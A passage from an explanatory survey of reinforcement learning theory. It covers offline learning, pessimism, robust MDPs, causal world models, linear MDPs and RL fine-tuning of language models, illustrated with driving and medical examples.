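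Coverage is also harder to measure than it appears from the formula. An engineer can count how often a situation occurs in the data, but can only predict, from the same data, how often the new policy would encounter it. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and holding the policy back if coverage is poor. This is sensible, but the estimate will be least reliable for situations that are rare in the data.

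### Pessimism

An offline learner that picks whichever action has the best record will often pick one that did well by chance. Suppose a clinic's records show that a standard treatment cured 540 of 900 patients, and that twenty rare treatments were each given to nine patients. Even if every rare treatment really cures only half its patients, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one of them cured seven or more of its nine. That treatment appears to cure at least 78 per cent, against 60 per cent for the standard one. An online learner would soon discover the error by trying the treatment on more patients, but an offline learner can't, so the error remains until real patients receive the treatment.

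The remedy is pessimism, in which the learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI add a bonus. With a penalty of 1/√n for n patients, the standard treatment scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 and the lucky one 0.78 − 0.33 = 0.45, so the learner keeps the standard treatment. In a task with many steps, the algorithm subtracts the penalty at every step as it works backwards through the Bellman equation, so even an action that doctors often took loses value if it leads to conditions they rarely recorded.

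In the finite case, the best guarantee that Yin and colleagues cite limits the loss, compared with an optimal policy, to about

Σ d\*(s, a) · √(Var(s, a) / (K · μ(s, a))).

The sum runs over all combinations of step, state and action. K is the number of recorded episodes, d\* is how often the optimal policy uses a combination, μ is how often the data contain it, and Var is the variance of the reward plus the value of the next state. Combinations that the optimal policy never uses add nothing to the sum, so the data need not include them.

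In the overtaking example, a million recorded episodes include 1,000 observations of overtaking. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, overtaking adds 0.1 × 10/√1,000, or about 0.03 points, to the possible loss. If the recorded drivers had overtaken as often as the new policy does, overtaking would add a tenth as much. This agrees with the ratio of 100, because reducing an error tenfold takes a hundred times the data.

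Yin and colleagues extend pessimism to problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Their algorithm gives less weight to records whose outcomes are noisy. In the finite case, the loss of an earlier pessimistic method grew with H², where H is the horizon, and accounting for the variance reduces this to H^1.5. For a horizon of 50, this cuts the data needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 50.

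Pessimism corrects for small samples but not for biased records. If doctors gave an aggressive treatment mainly to stronger patients, and the records don't show who was strong, the treatment looks better than it is. With nine hundred such records, the penalty is small but the bias remains. A pessimistic learner also isn't necessarily cautious, and will drive fast if it has plenty of recordings in which fast driving had a high average reward.

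### When good features and varied data are not enough

When there are too many states to count one by one, practical methods describe each pair of state and action by d numbers, called features, and estimate the pair's value as a weighted sum of them. This can give a reliable estimate for a situation missing from the data, because the learner can work out the weights from other situations. The approach works in ordinary prediction, but Wang and colleagues prove that it can fail badly when decisions follow one another.

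Estimating a policy's value from a fixed dataset can be impractical even under two generous assumptions. The first is that every policy's true value is exactly a weighted sum of d features. The second is that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, so the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is 1/d, the maximum for features of length at most 1. In some problems that satisfy both assumptions, every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For d = 10 and H = 20, (d/2)^H is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

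The example behind the proof is small. With ten features and 20 steps, it works like this.

1. Each step has five ordinary states and one special state, which we can call the hub. One action leads to the next step's hub. The other leads from each ordinary state to its counterpart at the next step.
2. For the action that leads to the hub, the features of the five ordinary states point in five separate directions. The hub's features are the sum of these five divided by √5. Its value therefore has to be the sum of their values divided by √5. If the five are equal, the hub is worth √5, or about 2.24, times as much as each of them.
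3. Before the last step, ordinary states pay nothing, so going to the hub is worth exactly what the next hub is worth. Values therefore grow by a factor of 2.24 with every step back from the end, and by a factor of 9.8 million over all 20 steps. The hubs pay just enough to make these values correct.
4. At the last step, each ordinary state pays +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. In one world the coin is fair. In the other, the average payment is about one ten-millionth.
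5. The agent starts in the first hub. Its policy is worth 0 in the world with the fair coin and 1 in the other.

The data contain all the ordinary states and both actions equally often, but they never include the reward at a hub. The records from the two worlds differ only in the coin. To detect a bias of one ten-millionth, a learner needs roughly ten million squared tosses, which is the source of the 95 trillion figure.

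The same example shows how errors multiply. A standard method fits the weights at the last step, uses them to estimate the values one step earlier, and continues back to the start. If its estimates for the five ordinary states at the last step are all 0.01 too high, its estimate for the hub is 5 × 0.01/√5 = 0.022 too high. One step earlier, the method overestimates the value of going to that hub by 0.022 from every ordinary state, so its estimate for the earlier hub is 0.05 too high. After ten steps the error is 31 points, in a task where the total reward can't exceed 20. Wang and colleagues note that the method's estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

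When H = 1, the same assumptions are enough because the learner fits its weights to observed rewards, not to its own estimates of later values. With d features and n observations, the squared error of the weights is about d/n, so a thousand observations bring it down to about 0.01 for ten features. In the example, an error can grow by a factor of √5 only once, and five times as much data makes up for that. Each further step multiplies the required data by five again.

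Running the policy for a single step would settle the question, because the first hub gives a reward of 0.55 in one world and zero in the other. A learner would learn more from that step than from trillions of records about other states. Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that no real log looks like this, because drivers who kept entering hubs would also have recorded what happened there. They prove another exponential bound for data from a single policy, although they have to weaken the assumption about features. In that setting, a learner can at least evaluate the policy that produced the data.

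Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar limit for endless tasks with a discount factor γ. Even with perfectly even data, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, d. If the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is γ²/d instead of the ideal 1/d, even unlimited data can fail. For γ = 0.98, the difference is only 4 per cent. In their example, all the recorded rewards are then zero, whatever the policy's true value.

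The exponential bound of Wang and colleagues does not apply under either of two stronger conditions. One is that the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. Their guarantee for this case multiplies together one factor per step, each measuring how far the features that the policy encounters next differ from those in the data. Over 20 steps, the product is 6.7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2, so the policy has to stay very close.

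The other condition is policy completeness, or Bellman completeness for a single policy, which requires that any weighted sum of the features is still a weighted sum of the features when carried back one step. The hub example breaks this condition. Only the correct values fit the features at every step, so a slightly wrong estimate for one hub no longer fits when carried back a step. If the condition holds and the data are spread evenly, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features.

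These are worst cases, and Yin and colleagues note that offline methods often do far better in practice than general bounds suggest. But the theorem shows that good features and varied data do not guarantee a reliable estimate of a new policy's value before deployment, unless the policy also stays near the recorded behaviour or the features meet a much stricter condition.

### Policies learned from patient records

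Researchers often try out offline learning in medicine because it has many records and good reasons not to experiment. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) present a procedure for learning treatment policies from one hospital's records. Dyspnea is shortness of breath, and loop diuretics are drugs that remove excess fluid. The researchers warn that earlier work often used methods that can overfit policies and evaluate them inaccurately. Their own study is a retrospective simulation, so it can't show what would happen to patients if doctors followed the policy.

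*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* describes a learned policy for prescribing herbal medicine to people with a chronic bowel disease. The policy can recommend only levels of treatment intensity that doctors had used, which limits the problem of coverage. However, the researchers evaluated the policy with a statistical model of the reward, so an error in that model would also distort the policy's estimated value. They also found a link between remission and treatment that agreed with the policy, but they acknowledge that better care in other respects may explain it. They regard the policy as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective studies before routine use.

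*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system trained on a European registry of patients with a common stomach infection, using the treatment each patient received and whether it worked. If each treatment counts as a separate decision, the horizon is a single step (H = 1), so errors cannot compound over later steps. Even so, the developers say that doctors are not using the system to make decisions for new patients and should not yet do so, because it is unfinished and uncertified.

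Results from past records can't replace a prospective trial, in which doctors follow the policy for some patients and compare them with others. Suppose a policy is meant to reduce relapses from 20 to 15 per cent. By the standard formula, a randomised trial needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a large trial, but it needs far less data than the worst-case bounds require, because it observes the policy's results directly. But it exposes patients to the policy before anyone knows whether it is better. Its result also applies to the hospitals and patients in the trial, which can change.

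### The worst world within a set distance

A policy may perform exactly as tested and still fail once the world differs from the training environment. The robust MDP is the standard model for this problem. The designer starts with a nominal table of transition probabilities, for instance from a simulator, and adds an uncertainty set, which contains every table within a distance σ of the nominal one. A policy's robust value is its value in the worst of these worlds, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. The Bellman equation becomes

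Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the smallest average of V(s′) over all P in the set.

Suppose that after braking, a car has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a state worth 40 points, a 9 per cent chance of one worth 20, and a 1 per cent chance of a collision, worth 0. The average is 37.8. One way to measure the distance between two distributions is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If that distance is limited to σ = 0.05, then in the worst case, five percentage points of probability move from the best outcome to the collision. The chance of a collision rises to 6 per cent, and the average falls to 35.8.

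Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much more data a robust policy requires than an ordinary one. They assumed a simulator that the learner can set to any state. Under total variation, they found, the number of samples is about

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²).

This number of samples is never larger than the number needed for an ordinary MDP. In the driving task without traffic lights, with γ = 0.98, about 50 steps matter. Learning an ordinary policy then takes 2.5 billion simulated steps, and learning a robust one takes the same number if σ is at most 0.02. At σ = 0.2, learning the robust policy takes only 250 million.

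The result is different for the χ² divergence, which measures changes relative to the nominal probabilities:

χ² = Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′),

where P⁰ is the nominal distribution. At σ = 1, Shi and colleagues prove that a robust policy needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as an ordinary one. That is 125 billion for the driving task, and for very large σ the requirement keeps growing.

To show why the distance matters so much, the table gives the probability of a single rare accident in the worst world.

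| Nominal probability | Total variation, σ = 0.05 | χ² divergence, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 11% |

Under total variation, it hardly matters whether the nominal probability of an accident is zero or one in ten thousand, so the learner doesn't need to find out. Under χ², that difference determines whether the accident is impossible or happens once in a hundred times in the worst case, and the learner must observe the same action tens of thousands of times to tell the two apart. The choice of distance also affects safety directly, because a set based on χ² excludes events with zero probability under the nominal model. For example, if the simulator has no burst tyres, the robust policy is not designed to handle them.

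### Choosing the size of the set

The saving under total variation comes with a guarantee that is of little use to a passenger. At σ = 0.05, the car in the worst world has a 5 per cent chance at every step of ending up in the worst state on the list, whatever it does. Over 50 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 92 per cent. At σ = 0.2, the car is likely to get there within about five steps, so later steps hardly count and the learner's problem is shorter and therefore easier. To keep the risk over 50 steps to about 5 per cent, σ has to be about 0.001, and at that size robustness saves no data.

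Such a small set leaves out most of the changes that matter on a road. If snow lowers the chance that a braking car stops in time from 99 to 60 per cent, the distance for that action is 0.39. A set large enough to include snow also includes worlds in which nearly four in ten actions of any kind end in the worst state, because Shi's model uses the same σ for every state and action and lets the worst case change each one separately. This keeps the calculation manageable, but snow makes braking worse everywhere at once and leaves many other things unchanged.

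The mathematics doesn't determine σ. Shi and colleagues note that researchers often pick the set by hand, as a small ball around the nominal model. A designer can do better by measuring how much the probabilities have varied across recordings from several cities and seasons. That covers known variation, but not a new kind of vehicle or an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as the strong Go programs faced. If the real world lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies.

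### Learning robustness from ordinary experience

Shi's method needs a simulator and has to store a full table of S²A probabilities, which is five million for the driving task. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025, revised October 2026) learns from one continuous run in the nominal world instead of a simulator. Instead of the full table, it stores only a few numbers for each of the 5,000 combinations of state and action.

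The car gathers experience only in the nominal world. Jiao and Li solve this problem by changing what the algorithm learns from each step. With σ = 0.05, their method works as follows.

1. The car takes an action and observes the next state.
2. If that state is among the best 5 per cent of outcomes for this action, the algorithm calculates as if the car had landed in the worst state instead. Otherwise it uses the state that the car observed.
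3. It moves its estimate for the action a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the state from step 2.

Under total variation, the algorithm can reproduce the worst-case environment by replacing the best outcomes with the worst state. It also has to estimate where the best 5 per cent of outcomes begin. It does this in stages, so that it never applies a threshold to the data it used to estimate that threshold. This replacement method is specific to total variation and does not work for χ².

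Up to logarithms, the number of steps required is

1 / (m · ε² · (1 − γ)³ · max(1 − γ, σ)) + t / (m · (1 − γ)),

where m is the long-run share of the rarest combination of state and action, and t is the time the run takes to forget where it started. The main term is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the best possible rate. Jiao and Li think that no algorithm of this type can avoid the factor, since earlier work proved as much for ordinary Q-learning. For the driving task with σ at most 0.02, the main term is 125 billion steps if the car uses all 5,000 combinations equally often. If the rarest one occurs once in a million steps, it is 25 trillion.

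Protection against a change of environment therefore still depends on coverage, so the car has to try every action in every state of the nominal environment repeatedly, including accelerating towards a stationary vehicle. The theorem also assumes that the run keeps returning to all states, which means the car must be able to continue after any collision. These conditions are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road.

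### What an agent must know in order to adapt

A robust policy is a compromise, because it has to be tolerable in every world in the set. A good driver does better by changing behaviour only on roads reported to be icy. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that an agent needs an approximate causal model to do nearly as well as possible after each of a large range of changes. Such a model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly. Unlike a table of correlations, it can predict the effects of changes from outside.

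Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection. Nine in ten infected patients have a fever, as do one in ten of the others. A doctor should treat a patient if the chance of infection is above 20 per cent. The records are equally consistent with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. The doctor then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, half of these patients are still infected, and the doctor should treat everyone. If fever causes infection, only 10 per cent are infected, and the doctor should treat no one. A doctor who chooses correctly must know which causes which, and an observer can learn this from the doctor's choice.

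The proof also recovers the probabilities by finding the point where the best decision changes. Suppose a second drug has cured a random share q of the patients on the ward. A perfect doctor stops treating the patients when q passes 60 per cent. At that point, 40 per cent of the original infection rate equals the threshold of 20 per cent, so the original rate was 50 per cent. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, enough questions like this reveal every causal link and probability that bears on the outcome. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the switching points are slightly off, and the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret. Weak causal links may then go undetected. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

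The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must have low regret after every "local" change to any variable, including hidden ones, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change resets or shifts a variable without looking at the others, as the fever drug does.
- The best decision must depend on how the world behaves, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The decision must not affect the part of the world that determines the outcome. Diagnosis fits this description, but driving doesn't, because braking changes where the car will be. Ordinary MDPs are therefore outside the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them, since this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

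The agent in the theorem also knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change requires at least as much knowledge. "Learning a causal model" here means that someone who could observe the agent's decisions under all the changes could reconstruct the model from them. Engineers might still be unable to find the model inside a neural network. A system that did well in ten tests doesn't need a complete causal model either, since ten tests are far from all possible changes. Richens and Everitt expect such a system to have learned only part of the model.

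The theorem limits what offline learning can guarantee. In the fever example, a million more records of the same kind would not show whether infection causes fever. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can therefore be guaranteed to choose well on the new ward from those records alone. The missing knowledge can come from physiology, from an experiment that deliberately lowers the fever, or from data on the new ward. For example, if lowering the fever prevented infection, a smaller share of patients there would be infected. But this would show only after the drug had been in use, and by then the doctor would already have had to decide whom to treat.

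## Which representations make learning efficient, and whether anyone can check them

The doctor in the fever example reasons about infection and fever, which someone has already picked out as the variables that matter, but a car with a camera starts from pixels. A black-and-white image of just 8 by 8 pixels can take 2⁶⁴ forms, about 18 billion billion. If each counts as a state, the rate for finite MDPs, SAH³/ε², gives 4.6 × 10²⁵ episodes for the driving task's actions, horizon and accuracy. Real cameras have far more pixels, so a car almost never sees exactly the same image twice, and a learner that keeps a separate count for every image would rarely count any of them more than once.

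Learners therefore rely on features, such as the gap and the speed, and a neural network often computes them. A table of states can represent any value function, but a weighted sum of d features can represent only some, so the guarantees depend on how well the features fit the value function.

### Features that are nearly right

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a good fit is enough. They assume that for every policy, some weighted sum of the features predicts the policy's value from each state and action to within δ. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, so δ = 0.1 means an error of at most a tenth of the range. They prove that a learner may still need on the order of

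min(S, 2ᴴ, e^(dδ²/16))

episodes to find a policy within half a point of the best. The number becomes exponential in the horizon once δ exceeds a threshold of about √(H/d). With 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and 55,000 features, it is about 10¹⁵.

The proof uses a tree of roads.

1. The car starts at the root and turns left or right at each of 49 forks, so there are 2⁴⁹, or 563 trillion, end points. One of them pays 1. Nothing else in the tree pays anything.
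2. Each place in the tree gets 55,000 random numbers as its features, scaled so that the list has length 1. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles. Multiplying the features of two different places term by term and adding up gives a number close to 0, whereas the same calculation for one place with itself gives 1.
3. At each level, exactly one place lies on the way to the reward. Using that place's own features as the weights gives a prediction of 1 there and a prediction within 0.1 of 0 everywhere else. The true best values are 1 and 0, so the features are accurate to within 0.1.
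4. The learner doesn't know these weights. When it reaches an end point and finds nothing, the result is consistent with the right weights for almost every other end point. It can rule out only about one end point per episode.

The number of features has to grow only in proportion to the number of levels, while the number of end points doubles with each level. The bound holds even if the learner is given every transition and can start from any state, so that only the location of the reward is unknown.

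The same features are good enough for supervised learning, in which a learner predicts the answers to new examples from labelled ones. Suppose a learner sees the rewards at randomly drawn end points and must predict the rewards at others drawn in the same way. It can predict 0 every time and will be wrong once in 563 trillion cases. Du and colleagues point out that, for any fixed distribution of examples, the number needed for good predictions grows only polynomially. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy determines which states occur, and an optimal policy visits only the rewarded end point, which random examples practically never include.

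A single expert demonstration that reaches the reward would solve the problem. Du and colleagues describe this as an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation, and it helps explain why demonstrations are so useful for training robots. They also show that in a variant of the tree, a weighted sum of features picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, yet the learner still needs exponentially many episodes to find the weights.

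A tree with a single reward at the end is an extreme case. A car on a road collects some reward at every step, and a bad turn usually lowers its reward soon afterwards. The tree's effective horizon, as Laidlaw and his co-authors define it, is nearly as long as the whole episode, so PPO and DQN would probably fail on it too. Du and colleagues acknowledge that further assumptions, for example about the rewards, could make a crucial difference. But they also note that almost any random choice of features produces the problem, so nobody has to choose the features maliciously. The theorem therefore refutes the common argument that a learner must be efficient because its features predict values to within a few per cent.

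Exact features can be much better than nearly exact ones. Du and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy that in a world without randomness, a learner whose features fit the optimal values perfectly needs only polynomially many episodes. The best-known positive results for worlds with randomness make additional assumptions.

### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make the assumption about the environment itself. In a linear MDP, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features:

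r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)·θ_d
P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)·μ_d(s′)

The designer supplies the features φ. The learner doesn't know θ or μ, which may differ from step to step.

A linear MDP is easiest to picture when its features are shares that add up to 1. Suppose every action on the road leads to some mixture of three typical outcomes: the gap grows, stays the same or shrinks. For one camera image, braking might have shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each outcome is a probability distribution over the next images and can be arbitrarily complicated. If the three outcomes are worth 40, 35 and 10 points on average, braking is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 35 = 38.5 points. The same three averages apply to every image, so the learner has to estimate only three numbers per step. This argument works for any policy, so the value of every policy in a linear MDP is an exact weighted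 sum of the features.

Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, is an optimistic form of least-squares value iteration. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step.

1. For every recorded transition at this step, it adds the reward to the best estimated value of the state that followed. This sum is the target.
2. It finds the weights for which the weighted sums of features come closest to the targets, measured by squared error, with a small penalty on large weights.
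3. It adds a bonus of β/√m to each estimate, where β is proportional to d · H and m is an effective number of observations. It cuts off any value above H.
4. After reaching the first step, it drives one episode and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The effective number of observations, m, replaces the count N in UCBVI and lets the car learn about images it has never seen. Suppose the car has 100 records of actions that lead only to the first outcome and 4 of actions that lead only to the second. An action in a new image that mixes the two equally then has m = 1/(0.25/101 + 0.25/5), or about 19. The extra 1 in each denominator comes from the penalty. The car has never taken this action in this image, but it has as much information about the action as if it had tried it there about 19 times.

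Jin and colleagues prove that regret over T steps is at most √(d³H³T), up to constants and logarithms. Since T is K episodes of H steps, an average loss of ε takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. With ten features and the driving task's horizon and accuracy, this comes to 25 billion episodes. That is ten times the figure for a table of 1,000 states, but it doesn't depend on how many pixels the camera has.

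Two later algorithms reach the best possible rate, a regret of about d√(H³K), and reduce the figure for ten features to 50 million episodes. They are LSVI-UCB+, from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), and LSVI-UCB++, from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022). The first published proof for LSVI-UCB+ was wrong in how it constructed the optimistic values, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Its regret bound was therefore unproved until the work on LSVI-UCB++ provided a fix.

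No real road is exactly linear in ten features. Jin and colleagues therefore consider environments that differ from a linear MDP by at most ζ, measured for transitions by total variation distance. Their algorithm still works, but it may lose up to about ζdH² additional points per episode, and this loss does not shrink with more data. For d = 10 and H = 50, the bound is 25,000ζ, so an error of 1 per cent allows a loss of 250 points in a task where the maximum is 50. To keep the additional loss below half a point, the features must describe every transition to within 0.00002. Checking a single probability near a half that precisely would take more than 600 million observations of the same situation.

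This guarantee doesn't contradict the tree, because total variation adds up the errors over all possible next states. Du and colleagues show that predicting each transition probability to within δ is not enough. With trillions of possible next states, tiny errors can add up to a completely wrong prediction.

### Why true values are not enough

Realizability assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true value function. Bellman completeness is a much stronger assumption, because it requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class, even a wrong one, produces another function in the class. The wrong functions matter because a learner works backwards from its own estimates, which are never exactly right.

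For example, suppose the learner uses a single feature, which equals 1 in both of two situations at the first step. One gives a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 1, while the other gives no reward and leads to a situation worth 2. Both first-step situations are therefore worth 2, which a weight of 2 represents exactly. At the second step, the feature values are 1 and 2, so a weight of 1 represents those values exactly too, and the true values are realizable.

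Suppose the learner estimates the second weight as 1.1. The later situations appear to be worth 1.1 and 2.2, so the targets for the first step are 2.1 and 2.2. No weight fits both targets, because the feature has the same value in both first-step situations. The learner has to choose a compromise, which depends on which situation is more common in its data. In the hub example from offline learning, similar errors grow at every step.

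A linear MDP satisfies Bellman completeness for weighted sums of its features, because the expected value of any function of the next state is such a sum. Jin and colleagues also prove a near-converse. If there are finitely many states, and each has two actions with different features, completeness for all policies requires the transitions to be linear in those features. Assuming completeness in this sense is therefore a strong assumption about how the environment behaves.

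Enlarging the function class isn't a reliable remedy. A larger class is more likely to contain the true value function, which makes realizability easier to satisfy, but completeness can become harder to satisfy because the class must also contain the Bellman backup of each added function.

The Bellman-eluder dimension extends the theory beyond weighted sums. As Steier explains, it adapts the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of surprises, to the Bellman equation. A surprise is a new state and action where two candidate functions still disagree clearly, even though they nearly satisfy the equation on everything so far. If the dimension is finite, the number of episodes grows only polynomially with it and with the horizon. The tree shows why realizability alone is not enough. A class with one candidate for each possible location of the reward has 563 trillion candidates,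 including the exact truth. This is small by the standards of supervised learning, where the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, here 34. But every end point can be a new surprise, so the dimension is about 563 trillion.

### Testing the assumptions on data

Steier proposes a test that an engineer can run before trusting a guarantee for linear features.

1. Collect episodes with a random or otherwise varied policy, and set some of them aside.
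2. Fit the weights on the rest, working backwards from the last step as LSVI-UCB does, but without the bonus.
3. On the episodes set aside, compare each fitted value with the reward plus the fitted value of the next state. The difference is the Bellman residual.
4. Pass the features if the mean squared residual is at most ε² at every step.

Steier also explains how to interpret a failure. Residuals that are large everywhere suggest that the features can't represent the true values. If the residuals are small near the end of the episode and grow towards the beginning, the problem is more likely to be completeness, because errors build up as the calculation moves backwards. This helps with diagnosis, and a test of this kind will often expose bad features with little effort.

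It can also reject good ones, because the squared residual includes random variation in outcomes. Suppose a car has a 1 per cent risk of a collision at the next step and will otherwise collect another 46 points. Even with correct values, the mean squared residual in this situation is about 21, while the limit for ε = 0.5 is 0.25. A tester with a simulator can repeat the same step many times, measure this noise and subtract it. This is rarely possible with recordings from a real camera, because they hardly ever contain the same state twice.

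Features that wrongly pass the test are the more serious problem for safety. If an engineer tests the features of the tree on a million random drives, the chance that any drive reaches the reward is about one in 563 million. The rewards in the data will almost certainly all be zero, which makes the fitted weights and residuals zero too. The features then pass, even though a learner using them needs around 10¹⁵ episodes. The test measures the fit only where the random policy drove, but the trained policy will go elsewhere. It also checks only one fitted function per step, whereas completeness is a claim about every function in the class.

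The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because errors can add up over an episode. A residual of 0.5 at each of 50 steps could add up to 25 points, half the car's maximum reward for the episode.

Steier illustrates the test with the pole-balancing task CartPole. The suggested features are the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular speed, and a fifth feature that is 1 for a push right and 0 for a push left. With these features, the difference between the estimated values of pushing right and pushing left is the same in every state. At any given step, the resulting policy therefore pushes the same way whether the pole is falling left or right, so it can't balance the pole. These features would be inadequate even if the residuals were small. An engineer can find this fault without data by checking which policies the features can express.

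Steier judges that PAC guarantees are largely absent for practical neural networks, which change their features during training. A theory exists for extremely wide networks trained in very small steps, but these behave almost like models with fixed features. As with assumptions about smoothness, data can refute an assumption about features but can't confirm it.

### Few samples, too much computing

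A bound on the number of samples does not limit the computing time needed to learn from them. For example, a page of English encrypted with a 128-bit key is usually enough to determine the key, because only one key turns it into readable text. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys to try.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) uses cryptography to show that exploring, as in reinforcement learning, can be computationally harder than predicting, as in supervised learning. Such results depend on the assumption, which encryption also relies on, that certain problems have no fast solution. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, cite this result among others when they say that the known methods of active exploration use data sparingly but can't run efficiently in their most general form.

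LSVI-UCB is one of the exceptions because it runs in polynomial time. Even so, with ten features and five actions, 25 billion episodes take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or half a year on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Algorithms for more general function classes often have to search all the candidate functions that fit the data. Engineers who can't run such a search use an approximation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

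### What a pretrained model contributes

Developers of language models usually train a base model to predict text before they use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The base model has already learned features from the text, and it produces some good answers before it receives any reward. Foster and colleagues study how much this head start matters.

In their setting, the model receives a prompt and draws a response, and a person or a program rates it. The aim is a high average rating, minus β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base model. The new policy reweights the base model's responses according to a weighted sum of d features. The key quantity is the coverage coefficient,

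C = the largest value of (probability of a response under the best policy) / (probability under the base model).

C is the same kind of ratio as concentrability in offline learning, with the base model in place of the recorded data. It is roughly the number of responses a developer has to draw from the base model to get a good one. If the best policy nearly always produces one particular proof, and the base model produces that proof once in a thousand attempts, C is about 1,000.

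Foster and colleagues count ratings and drawn responses separately, because ratings by people or proof checkers can be slow and expensive.

| Method | Ratings needed | Responses drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, which rates whatever the current policy produces | grows with C | grows with C |
| XPO, which seeks out informative responses | does not depend on C | no efficient way to run it is known |
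| SpannerSampling, the new algorithm | does not depend on C | grows with C |

They prove that the last column can't be improved in general. Unless an algorithm obtains ratings for at least an eighth of all possible responses, it has to draw about C responses, up to a cap that depends on β and d. The proof uses a single hidden response that earns a high reward but that the base model almost never produces. A learner can find it by searching through the possible weights, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or by drawing from the base model until the response appears.

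SpannerSampling draws many responses but needs few ratings. In its first phase, it compares pairs of responses from the base model and has a pair rated only if its features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. The number of such pairs is limited by d, however many responses the algorithm draws. In the second phase, it fits a reward model to the ratings, draws more responses from the base model and keeps those that score well under the reward model. It ignores the reward model's estimate wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty. With ten features, rewards up to 1, and β and ε both 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 ratings. For C = 1,000, the bound on drawn responses is about ten trillion, so the algorithm is a theoretical benchmark rather than a practical method. The finished policy must also draw about C responses from the base model for each answer.

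A response consists of many small pieces, and exploring them one at a time can make learning much more efficient. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If the learner can return to any partial proof and explore the next step from there, the number of attempts it needs depends on the coverage of a single step, which is about 2. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this type, but only under the additional assumption that the best policy can be written as one that chooses one piece at a time.

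All of this concerns policies whose features stay fixed. Foster and colleagues mention some evidence that features stay approximately fixed when fine-tuning large models, and they offer their results as a starting point for the general case.

### New abilities or better odds

Whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about the answer. They usually measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt,

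pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time (pass@1) has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) and a more than 99.99 per cent chance in 1,000 (pass@1000). If training raises its success rate to 80 per cent, the model seems to have gained a new ability when it is tested with one attempt, but a test with 1,000 attempts would have shown the ability before training.

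*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics. The experimenters selected 29 school-level problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next word but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model then tried each problem 64 times, with some randomness. It solved every problem at least once, and 23.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded. For these problems, training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

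The evidence is clear but narrow, because the problems are easy, the model is small, and 29 is not many. Pass@k also counts correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, and with 64 attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number, a model can sometimes guess correctly. The same study concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning when the model has room to improve.

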